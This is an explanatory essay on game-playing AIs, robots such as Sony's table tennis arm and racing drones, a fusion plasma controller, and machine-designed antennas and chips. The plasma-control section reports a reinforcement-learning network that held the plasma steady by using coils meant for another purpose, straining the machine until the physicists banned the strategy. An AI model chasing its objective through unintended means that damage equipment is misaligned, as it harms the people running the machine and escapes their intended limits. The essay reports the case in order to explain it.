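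Accounts differ on how good Move 37 was. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes it as decisive, saying that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place to win the game. Analysis with KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, suggests the move mattered less. KataGo's main developer writes in *What was so great about Move 37* that the program's assessment of the game hardly changes over that move and the next few, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

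KataGo provides better evidence on this point because it compares the position before and after the move. A stone can be useful a hundred moves later without having decided the game. But the move was good, and the best players in the world had not considered it. In a remark on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee said it changed his mind about whether the program was creative.

A recent KataGo network, which learned from its own games, gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search, making it a fairly ordinary candidate. A network trained on human games gave it a probability of one in 10,000. According to the developer, no critical tactics depend on the move, and the positions it can lead to are easy to see. The difficulty is judging whether those positions will prove good over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals at the time could not judge this, and the developer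 doubts that anyone could put that judgement into useful words.

### Corner sequences and the rook's pawn

Go players have spent centuries working out joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners that give both sides a fair result. AlphaGo Zero discovered many of them on its own. According to Silver and colleagues' paper on the program, after three hours of training it was still capturing stones greedily, much as a human beginner would. At ten hours, the corner move it played most often was weak. By 47 hours, it most often played a sequence that is common in professional games, and it later dropped that sequence for a previously unknown variation.

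AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an odd order. One of the first things people learn is the ladder, a series of forced moves leading to a capture that can run right across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, after many ideas that people find harder.

The sequence it had used at 47 hours was an invasion at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges of a corner. Professionals had long considered this a poor way to open the game, because the invader gets a small, safe corner while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Baker and Hui (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe how an earlier AlphaGo improved the invasion by leaving out some of the usual exchanges. This made the corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent much less influence. Professionals soon began trying it in official games.

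AlphaZero's best-known habit in chess is pushing its rook's pawn, the one on the edge of the board, to h6 when the opponent has castled on the king's side. This puts the pawn next to the king's defences. Press and Golubev cite the push as an idea that chess masters picked out, and explain that the pawn restricts the enemy king's movement. Players who have castled on the same side usually learn to leave this pawn on its starting square, because it helps shelter their own king.

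In one of the games that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published from AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, both sides castled on the king's side. AlphaZero, playing White, pushed its h-pawn to h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42. Three moves later, Stockfish's queen retreated to the corner beside its own king. The pawn guarded the neighbouring square and a white rook soon blocked the diagonal, so the queen had no safe way out. Stockfish gave up the queen for the rook on move 56, and the game ended four moves later. No single threat justified the pawn's advance when it began, but it left Black with less room to defend for the rest of the game.

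AlphaZero plays a great deal of ordinary chess alongside these strange-looking moves. During training, it rediscovered the 12 openings that people play most often and used each of them frequently.

### Bets that seem far too big

In chess or Go, a player can choose a move by judging the resulting position. Sokota and colleagues explain that in a game with hidden information, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other hands or hidden pieces, because the opponent has to use that to guess what the player is holding. This is why poker players have to bluff partly at random.

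The same dependence makes self-play harder. A program that always plays rock can learn to beat itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again, without ever settling on a strategy. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, dampens these cycles by using a penalty to keep its strategy from going to extremes and matching the size of each strategy change to the strength of that penalty. Both start large and shrink during training. In a game, it samples plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out the possible moves under each one, and raises the probabilities of the moves that did well. It then selects its move according to those probabilities.

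The poker program Libratus became known for overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Its co-creator Noam Brown said in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce that people would usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes trying to decide whether to call. (Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as using a neural network, but it did not.)

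A simplified last round of betting shows why this can be good play. The pot is 100, and the bettor has either a hand that cannot lose or a worthless one. The defender's hand beats only the bluffs. If the bettor bets 1,000, the defender can fold and win nothing, or call, risking 1,000 to win 1,100. Calling breaks even when a share *b* of these bets are bluffs:

1,100*b* = 1,000(1 − *b*), so *b* = 1,000 / 2,100, or about 48 per cent.

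Almost half of the bettor's bets can therefore be bluffs. If 60 per cent were bluffs, the defender would gain 260 on average by calling. If only 30 per cent were, the defender would lose 370 on average by calling and so would always fold, and the bettor would win only the pot with winning hands.

The defender must also choose how often to call. A bluff risks 1,000 to win 100, so it breaks even when the defender calls a share *q* of the time:

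1,000*q* = 100(1 − *q*), so *q* = 100 / 1,100, or about 9 per cent.

With these frequencies, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The same sums for other bets show what the bettor gets from the extra size:

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bets that can be bluffs | How often the defender should call | Average winnings of an unbeatable hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 67% | 133 |
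| 100 | 33% | 50% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 9% | 191 |
| 10,000 | Just under 50% | 1% | 199 |

Winning hands earn more from a bigger bet, even though the defender calls it much less often, and the bettor can also bluff more often. Most of the benefit is gained by the time the bet reaches 1,000. In real poker the bettor's strong hands are rarely unbeatable, so an overbet with the wrong mix of hands can lose a lot of money. Brown thought strong players had ignored overbets partly because bad players made them for no good reason.

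The calculation also shows why someone watching a single hand may not be able to follow Libratus's play. If Libratus bet 1,000 with a worthless hand, the explanation lay in how often it would have made the same bet with a winning hand, which can't be seen from one hand alone.

### Germany builds a navy

In Diplomacy, Germany usually relies on armies. The program Diplodocus, which played the version without negotiation, built mainly fleets in the early game and tried to take Scandinavia. The expert player Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely unintuitive, because the fleets could not really defend Germany and left its western border open to France. But it worked very well. Most French players had a chance to attack but didn't, because they saw no threat to themselves in a German navy.

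Diplodocus took similar risks elsewhere. Playing England in one game, it abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. Playing Italy, it moved into a home territory of Zijlstra's Austria, which is normally an act of war. It then gave his units support that served no tactical purpose, which he took as an offer of friendship. Once he had left himself a little exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

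Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to the players' goals. Reinforcement learning favours whatever gives the highest average result, while people often give extra weight to the worst case. Suppose a cautious opening always earns 30 points, while a risky one earns 50 in seven games out of ten and nothing in the rest. The risky opening averages 35, so a program that maximises its average will choose it, while a person may prefer the certain 30.

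Zijlstra more or less confirmed this. He suspected that he and other experts could improve their average by copying the naval opening in full, but he hated the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. His reluctance may be reasonable, since someone who plays a few important games a year may care more about consistent results than about an average over thousands. The average also depends on the opponents, and a naval Germany would do worse once French players learned to attack it.

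### Where the strangeness comes from

Game programs can examine lines that no person has time for, but the amount of search alone cannot explain AlphaZero's style. In chess it looked at about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish looked at 70 million. Go programs have a bigger advantage in judgement over a whole game than in deep calculation. KataGo's developer says that professionals can still occasionally outcalculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, but that nobody outplays them by having better judgement.

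Search still makes a program much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching and 5,185 when it searched. KataGo's developer describes search mainly as a filter that removes tactical blunders from the network's suggestions. But in a program trained by the AlphaZero loop, those suggestions partly reflect what the network learned from millions of earlier searches. An idea that the network now suggests immediately may have taken a great deal of searching to find during training.

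A program that hasn't learned from people can also try moves that people have learned to avoid. Silver and colleagues tested this by training a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. That copy was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught version could beat it within a day of starting training. Fan Hui similarly attributed Move 37 to the program's freedom from human tradition. That explanation fits AlphaGo Zero better than the AlphaGo that played Lee, which had started by imitating people. The earlier program could still play Move 37 because its search could override the habits it had learned.

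Tolerance of risk explains the German navy but not the Go moves. A Go program that maximises its chance of winning will give up a large lead for a smaller, safer one, which can look timid, while a Diplomacy program that maximises its average score can look reckless. Both programs are doing much the same thing, and whether people see caution or daring depends on what they would have protected themselves.

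AlphaGo did not protect territory, because the result used in its training recorded only who won. It would choose a move with an 85 per cent chance of winning, probably by half a point, over one with an 80 per cent chance of winning, probably by a wide margin. Yudkowsky explained the even-looking games this way, though after the fourth he allowed that they might be a quirk of the search algorithm.

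AlphaGo gave a clearer example in a later game that Baker and Hui describe, when it played six stones in a row along the second line. According to a Go proverb, the second line brings only defeat, and these stones gained just four points of territory while making the opponent stronger. But they kept the opponent's stones apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down the influence it had given away until it had a winning advantage. Keeping enemy stones apart is an ordinary aim in Go, but most players would have refused to strengthen the opponent this much to achieve it.

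## Can machines beat people at handling things in the physical world?

Machines have beaten some very good people at physical tasks like returning a ball or flying a drone, but only at a few such tasks, and not yet reliably. AlphaGo only had to choose a point on the board. A person placed the stone, and it stayed there. A machine doing these physical tasks also has to work out where things are from imperfect sensors and move in time, and no two attempts go exactly alike.

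### Sony's table tennis robot

Sony's AI division built Ace, a robot arm with eight joints that plays table tennis. In good human play, the ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*.

Nine cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second, and a computer combines them to locate the ball. Three more sensors, which register only changes in brightness, follow the ball through moving mirrors and telephoto lenses to measure its spin. This takes 10.2 milliseconds, during which a ball at 20 metres a second moves about 20 centimetres. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, and the same ball would cross the table in less time than that. Human players therefore have to start guessing from the opponent's movements before the opponent hits the ball.

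Ace learned to play by reinforcement learning in a simulation, starting from situations in recorded human games. One part of the program picks the kind of shot, and a neural network carries it out, correcting the swing up to 1,000 times a second.

### The matches

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, but won one game.

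Sony AI (2026) announced these results a year later and added that Ace had scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together scored eight from theirs. Ace returned more than 75 per cent of balls with spins of up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) a second, which is less than half the most extreme spin in human play.

Ace beat its first professional in December 2025. Between February and April 2026 it played eight more professionals, none of whom had faced it before. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of 24 best-of-three matches, of which Ace won 17. The first player to reach 11 points won the game, even at 11–10.

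| Opponent | Date (2026) | Best world ranking | Ace's wins–losses | Ace's win rate | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 17 February | 195 | 3–0 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 26 February | 32 | 3–1 | 75% | No |
| Ono (man) | 4 March | 296 | 0–3 | 0% | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 18 March | 32 | 2–0 | 100% | No |
| Okano (man) | 18 March | 179 | 2–0 | 100% | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 25 March | 13 | 3–0 | 100% | Yes |
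| Ryuzaki (man) | 25 March | 99 | 1–2 | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 25 March | 211 | 1–1 | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 21 April | 5 | 2–0 | 100% | Yes |

Ace won at least one match against seven of its eight opponents. It won seven of the ten matches that had external umpires and ten of the 14 that didn't. Those 14 were internal assessments, though Sony AI says they followed official rules. Leaving them out doesn't change Ace's win rate much.

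Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the women's team event, asked afterwards whether anyone could really beat the robot, Ace. Ono had beaten it three times seven weeks earlier without losing a game. Hirano more carefully estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women, which fits the first half of her estimate well. It won only four of its ten matches against men, none of whom had ever ranked higher than 99th, so 50th among men looks too high, if anything.

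First matches probably also overstate the robot's ability. Ryuzaki lost the first match in Sony AI's list 11–3, 11–2, then won the next two. But Igarashi won first and then lost, so these few matches don't show how quickly people would learn to play against Ace. It plays at a professional level, but it is not superhuman in the sense that Stockfish is.

### Where Ace's advantage comes from

Sony deliberately limited Ace's power, so the robot doesn't win by hitting harder. Its shots were about as fast as those of the 2026 professionals, and it could not match their most extreme spin. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien (2026), in *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, that a superhuman table tennis robot would be very easy to build, since it could suck in the ball and shoot it out faster than anyone could return it. The team instead tried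 to keep the arm's speed and reach close to those of a trained athlete, so that Ace would have to win by playing the game.

Hirano attributed most of the robot's advantage to consistency and positioning. She said it made no mistakes in a steady rally. It coped with both spin and hard hitting, and wherever she aimed, it seemed to be there already. It also moved into place early and stopped before hitting the ball, so she couldn't predict the direction of the shot. She said the strongest human players do this too.

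She also missed the psychology of a human match. A losing human opponent may become discouraged, and a winning one may get flustered if the other player stays calm. Ace just started again after a mistake, and she said, "I have no idea what it's thinking."

She may have had less to read than she imagined. In the 2026 version, a single network could play nine kinds of shot, aiming left, right or at the middle with three settings for spin. Sony AI explains that Ace chose among these at random during a match so that it would be less predictable. This is much simpler than planning a rally several shots ahead, as a chess program plans its moves. Ace's choice of shot probably contributed less to its wins than its ability to play any of the nine accurately from a good position.

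John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, thought the cameras made the contest unfair. He told O'Brien that he did not want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques" and a two-eyed human hardly stood a chance. His objection is reasonable, because Spranger's team limited the robot's arm to something like human speed and reach but did not similarly limit its vision. Much of the consistency that Hirano admired must depend on tracking the ball's exact position and spin.

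But good cameras alone don't make a good player. In August 2026, 12 teams entered robots in the table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that these robots had no cameras of their own and relied on ten high-speed cameras around the table. Seeing the ball, calculating its path in time and hitting it solidly were still challenges for them. Ono also beat Ace despite Ace's cameras.

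Sony AI improved almost everything about Ace at once between 2025 and 2026, so the changes don't separate these causes. It cut the delay in detecting the ball to 8.5 milliseconds, made the robot more than 4 kilograms lighter and fitted stronger motors. It also doubled the size of the network that controls the arm, trained it on shots from professional matches and rewarded it for moving early towards where it would hit the ball. Slowing Ace's vision to human speed and changing nothing else would be a better test of Billingsley's objection.

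At least one of its shots surprised Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Olympics. After watching it, he said, "I didn't think it was possible," but added that since the robot had done it, perhaps a person could too. Nakamura would not have predicted the shot, but he could see what it was and imagine somebody learning it, so it was much less mysterious to him than the air conditioner was to the eleventh-century householder.

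### Drone racing

Drone racing gives people and machines more similar information. Human pilots steer small quadcopters through gates at up to 100 miles an hour, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. An autonomous drone can use the same kind of camera, but it also carries sensors that measure its acceleration and rotation.

The first famous result came from a drone called Swift, which won several races against each of three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). Swift used a stereo camera, and its developers had trained part of the system with motion capture that measured the drone's true position. It flew on an indoor track under controlled conditions.

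In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology entered a race in Abu Dhabi that allowed no such help. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single ordinary camera, and chose the hall and the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's drone won the knockout tournament by beating three human world champions in a row. Its fastest time for two laps was 16.56 seconds. Two human pilots in the race for third place took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds.

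The heats were less of a contest than those times suggest. The organisers' results list no time for the human pilot in any of the drone's three heats, and none for either side in the final. Ferede told the European Space Agency (ESA) that the drone crossed the line first in the final. He also said the team had been retuning the network between runs, so the human pilots competed against the engineers' adjustments as well as a fast drone.

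The machine lost the next season's final, in January 2026. The South Korean pilot Minchan Kim raced a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, over nine heats, and after eight they had won four each. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes Kim often letting the drone lead in the early heats while he flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. In the last heat he pushed harder from the start, and the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

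TII Racing also set the fastest autonomous lap of that championship, 12.032 seconds, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. Speed was therefore not the problem. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that Kim could recover from a fall and the drone couldn't. Unfamiliar lighting could disrupt its camera, and air disturbed by another drone could disrupt its sensors. The machine has better reflexes than a person in this sport, but Kim used the more interesting tactics in that final.

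Kim's win is the most recent result in races between people and machines. The Delft paper came out in *Science Robotics* nine months after Kim's win, and *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported the 2025 victory without mentioning that a person had won since. A race planned for Columbus, Ohio, in November 2026 cannot show whether people or machines are faster, because its rules bar human pilots (DroneLife, 2026).

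Autonomous full-sized racing cars are a little further behind. In September 2026, Maher reported in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that they were a few seconds slower than human drivers.

### Practising in a simulation

AlphaZero could play millions of practice games within hours because a computer can simulate chess exactly from its rules. A robot cannot practise that quickly in the real world, where rallies take time and crashes break drones. Engineers therefore train the network in a simulation and then move it to the machine. They call the difference between the simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap, and small errors in the simulated physics can ruin what the network has learned.

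The Delft team made its simulation deliberately inaccurate, in a different way each time. For most of its networks, it varied the drone's properties, such as drag and motor response, by 40 or 50 per cent during training. A network that can fly all of these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one, whose properties nobody knows exactly. The network was tiny, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, and it sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second.

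Real completion times came close to the simulated averages. The simulation was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not properly model the drone's mistakes in judging its position from camera images. The team could also trade speed for safety. Its most reliable network took about 23 seconds to complete the course and succeeded in roughly 38 of its 43 flights, while the one that raced in the final took about 16 seconds.

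Sony's team put more effort into making the simulation accurate. The team used physical formulas for the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, and added corrections learned from real matches. Some serves that worked in simulation still failed on the robot, and the team had to discard them. For the 2026 matches, the team searched for serves that would work even when the ball's toss varied, and far fewer failed.

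A robot trained this way still depends on people for much of what it learns about top-level play. Ace could practise against professional shots only after it had played professionals and recorded their shots. AlphaZero trained against itself, so its opponent got stronger whenever it improved, but people have to arrange stronger opponents for Ace.

### The plasma and the wrong coils

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for research into nuclear fusion. It uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas, away from its walls. The plasma is too unstable for anyone to steer by hand, so the comparison here is between a learned controller and controllers that people designed.

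DeepMind worked with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne to train a network for this job by reinforcement learning. The physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a network could do the same. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalled the physicists' awe when the network held a plasma steady for two seconds.

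They then found that the network had done so by using coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose. This kept the plasma stable but put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that it was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break something. The researchers retrained the network without control of those coils, and it learned to hold the plasma without them.

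The experts easily understood this solution. They had not considered it because they knew it was a bad idea, while the network had no information about mechanical strain and no reward for avoiding it. The experts in Lausanne were right to be cautious, whereas machine play showed that Go professionals had been at least partly wrong to avoid certain moves, such as the early invasion at the 3-3 point. Someone who saw only that the Go move and the network's solution worked would have found them equally original.

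*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a network that kept the plasma at the right height through several runs of a real machine. The researchers trained the network in a simulation reconstructed from earlier runs and compared it there with two conventional controllers. They also added a standard correction, separate from the network, for lasting errors, to help make up for differences between the simulation and the machine. The stable plasma shows that the network can do the job, but not that it does it better than a well-designed conventional controller.

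### Robots and human hands

None of these machines has to pick anything up. Ace's racket is fixed to the end of its arm, and the ball sits in a cup before a serve. A racing drone flies best when it touches nothing, and the plasma controller only adjusts coils. These results give little idea of how well a robot would do ordinary manual tasks, such as packing a bag of mixed shopping, where the objects differ in shape and weight and some are fragile.

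Industrial robots have long been very fast, but Spranger pointed out to O'Brien that they repeat the same movement. He called speed one of robotics' fundamental problems today, especially in changing surroundings. Ace is an advance because it is fast even though the ball's movement keeps changing. It is still a single arm that uses one tool to hit one kind of object, in a specially equipped court.

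Humanoid robots come closest to having a general-purpose body, but their results are very uneven. In April 2026, one ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record. That took balance and endurance, but no skill with the hands. At the Games in August, the humanoid Expedition A3 exchanged fast rallies with the Olympic champion Ding Ning, without remote control or a script, according to Global Times. But this was an opening-ceremony demonstration, so Ding had no reason to try to win points. It is better evidence that a humanoid can keep a rally going than that it could beat her in a game, and it is almost no evidence of finer hand skills, such as tying a shoelace.

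## How do machines design structures that no engineer would draw?

Sony's engineers gave their table tennis robot a racket, and its program learned how to swing it. In inverse design, a program works out the shape of the object itself.

Engineers usually start from a familiar geometry and adjust its dimensions, as AlphaGalileo's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* describes for chips that carry light. With inverse design, they instead state the behaviour they want, and a program searches for a structure that produces it.

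The program must be able to alter the structure a little at a time, so the engineer describes it by many adjustable parts, such as a grid of cells that each hold metal or nothing. A simulator predicts how any version would behave, and a formula scores how far that is from the target. For a radio component, the score might be

*C*(*x*) = Σ |*S*(*x*, *f*) − *T*(*f*)|²

Here *x* is the list of cells, *S* is the predicted response at frequency *f*, *T* is the response the engineer asked for, and the sum runs over the frequencies that matter. The program keeps changing *x* to make *C* smaller. Someone then has to build and measure the result, because the simulator may be wrong.

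A computer can choose the changes by following a gradient, which measures how a slight change to each part would affect the score. Finding the gradient by trial would take a separate simulation for every cell. The adjoint method needs only two, however many cells there are. One simulation sends a wave forwards through the structure, and the other sends a wave backwards from where the designer wants the output. Combining the two fields at any point shows how much a small change of material there would help. *Inverse design of nanophotonic devices enabled by optimization algorithms and deep learning* describes researchers using such gradients to train a network that designs light-controlling surfaces. But a cell that holds either metal or nothing cannot change slightly, so designers have to allow in-between values and round them off later, which can spoil the design.

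Evolutionary search scores a pool of candidate designs, keeps the better ones, alters and combines them at random to make a new pool, and repeats. No step requires an explanation of why a candidate did well, but the method requires a great many simulations.

### NASA's bent wire

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites carrying antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden (2011) described the work in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. Each candidate was a set of instructions for drawing one arm of the antenna, such as how far to extend a wire or what angle to turn it. The program placed four copies of the arm around a centre, simulated the antenna, and scored how well it radiated in the required directions and how little power it reflected back.

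The winning antenna was a few centimetres tall and looked like a randomly bent paperclip. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the same job, with four wires wound in a helix. In tests, a pair of the contractor's antennas had an efficiency of 38 per cent, while a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. But this was only one contractor's design, and it may not have been the best that people could do. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team changed the requirements and evolved a new antenna within about a month.

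Later designers often replaced the drawing instructions with a grid. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, optimise a surface of cells that can form almost any antenna shape. *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) also uses a grid, and makes the search easier by requiring the pattern to be symmetrical.

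### Counting the patterns

A 16-by-16 grid has 256 cells, each either metal or empty, so it allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. A computer checking a billion patterns every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

A radio engineer working by hand joins a small stock of parts, mainly coils, capacitors and metal strips that guide a wave, in arrangements from textbooks. The grid can reproduce many of these, at least roughly, so the best pattern on a fine enough grid should match or beat the best conventional layout, but counting patterns doesn't show how much better it is. The Princeton group's *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) points out that there is no reason to believe the usual starting points lead anywhere near the best possible structure. They might still happen to lead quite close to it, and only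 building and measuring the new designs can settle the question.

### A fast stand-in for the simulator

A full simulation of a radio component is slow because it solves the equations of electromagnetism throughout the structure. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing*, an ordinary search also has to start from scratch for every new target. Many teams therefore train a surrogate model, a neural network that quickly predicts the simulator's output.

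*Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, to design a filter that would pass low frequencies and block high ones. The team divided a square about 12 millimetres across into 13 by 13 cells and simulated 100,000 random layouts. Rotating and mirroring these gave them 400,000 examples, which they used to train a neural network. The network took in the 169 cells and produced 114 numbers describing how much of a wave the layout would reflect or pass at 19 frequencies. Training took eight hours on one consumer graphics card.

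A genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary search, then used the network to score its candidates. The team built the resulting filter, and its performance closely matched the simulation. Signals up to 7 GHz passed through it losing less than 8 per cent of their power, while less than 1 per cent of the power got through above 9.5 GHz.

The training examples were a tiny fraction of the 7 × 10⁵⁰ possible layouts. They were enough because the network only had to learn how nearby pieces of metal affect a wave, and the same effects recur in many layouts.

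A surrogate saves time only if the designers use it enough. A search with 4,000 candidates in each round of evolution makes 100,000 predictions in 25 rounds. A team that wanted only one filter and could find it in fewer rounds might do better to run the simulator directly. Another option is a faster simulator based on formulas, as in *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)* (2025).

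Searches also tend to pick designs that the surrogate overrates. If thousands of candidates are about equally good, the one with the best predicted score probably ranks first because of a prediction error. Designers therefore check the winners with a full simulation before building anything.

### The Princeton chips

The best-known machine-designed chips came from Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues described them in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. The chips handle millimetre waves, the very high radio frequencies that some 5G phones and car radars use.

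*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the team trained a separate surrogate for each size of structure, from 10 by 10 cells to 25 by 25. The largest was half a millimetre across. The program generated 4,000 random layouts, picked those with predictions closest to the target, altered them at random to make another 4,000, and repeated the process. It designed a structure 0.3 millimetres across in about six minutes, about 5,000 times faster than the 21 days needed by traditional methods. The six minutes cannot include simulating the training examples, however.

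The team used the method to design antennas, filters, power splitters and resonators. They fabricated a few of the designs, which performed much as the surrogates had predicted.

The group's 2023 amplifier better shows how good such a chip can be. It has an unusual output matching network, a piece of metal that helps power pass from the transistors to the load without reflecting back. Conventional matching networks usually work well over a fairly narrow range of frequencies, but this amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, with a maximum output between 47 and 89 milliwatts. Its efficiency was much less striking than its range, as it turned 16 to 24.7 per cent of its electrical power into added signal power.

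Reports differ on how far the group's chips beat human designs. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarising an article by Sengupta, says that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* says only that the layouts matched or sometimes outperformed experienced engineers' designs. Neither names the rival chips or gives their performance figures. The second claim is safer, because an amplifier may cover an exceptional range of frequencies without being the most efficient at any of them.

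Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the generated designs did not work and that Sengupta still wanted human designers to correct them.

Since then, the group has automated more of the design. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) describes how it used reinforcement learning to choose the arrangement of a whole amplifier, along with inverse design for the metal structures. The group also uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a finished pattern in many small steps. (Google's AlphaChip, whose results are disputed, does a different job, arranging ready-made blocks on digital chips.)

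### Flipping one cell at a time

Trial and error can produce strange layouts without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program by Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student who works with Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. The program starts from a readable shape, such as a spiral, on a grid of up to seven layers. It adds or removes metal in one cell at random, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if the circuit improves. One component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts.

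A program that followed this rule strictly could get stuck at a layout that no single change improves, even if changing two cells together would help. But the results are good. Chenna's millimetre-wave power amplifiers were more than 30 per cent efficient and smaller than a grain of rice, and a commercial factory made the chips using its standard process.

Chenna told Gruet that generating enough examples to train a network for such designs would take several decades. That may be true, because multilayer structures are slow to simulate and their layers affect one another. Gruet also argues that no dataset could ever be large enough for 10³²⁴ layouts. This is less convincing, because the Chalmers network worked well after training on almost none of its possible layouts.

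Hashemi says he often asks himself why his student's designs are better than his own, and that he currently cannot explain it. In one of the group's amplifiers, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but the stages work very well together.

### "Humans cannot really understand them"

Sengupta's best-known comment on his chips is more modest when quoted in full. According to The Engineer, he said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

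A simulator can use the equations of electromagnetism, known since the nineteenth century, to calculate the current at every point of the layout. The team could also print out every candidate the search tried and its score. But engineers can't explain the resulting design as they would explain one of their own. In a conventional circuit, they can say that a coil cancels the effect of a certain capacitor, and they know roughly what will happen if they change the coil. In a grid of irregular metal, the same patch may carry the signal, store charge and disturb the patches around it at once, so the shape does not divide neatly into parts with separate functions.

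The Engineer instead says that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, and that nobody could understand such complexity. The number of configurations explains why people would be unlikely to find the layout, but not why they couldn't understand it afterwards. Chess also has more possible games than the universe has atoms, yet a beginner can follow many of them.

Engineers quoted on the subject mostly debate whether the method will replace them. The best evidence against Sengupta's remark comes from attempts to explain particular layouts, including one of his own.

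The Chalmers team moved a tiny glass-based probe over their filter and mapped the electric field at several frequencies. At frequencies that the filter passes, the signal followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, in places through cells that touched only at their corners. A gap one cell wide surrounded the path and separated it from other pieces of metal, which Zhou and colleagues think may slow the wave by storing charge. Near the cut-off, standing waves appeared, much as they do in a conventional filter made of parallel strips. At still higher frequencies, the energy stayed near the input and reflected back.

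An engineer can therefore give a rough account of how the filter works, though nobody specified any of those features. But this account is based only on resemblance. The team did not, for example, fill in the gap to see whether the filter failed as their explanation predicts.

Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, came closer to such a test. (This is Jonathan Zhou of Princeton, not Han Zhou of the Chalmers filter.) They gave layouts to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text, with one symbol for metal and another for an empty cell. Without a calculator or simulator, the model had to describe each layout as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary coils, capacitors and strips that should behave the same way.

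| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Trace which pieces of metal connect to what | Correct for all 22 layouts, apart from one missed single-cell island |
| Name the frequency an evolved layout was for, within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Improve a layout that failed its specification | 7 of 7 |
| Bring it within the specification | 5 of 7 |

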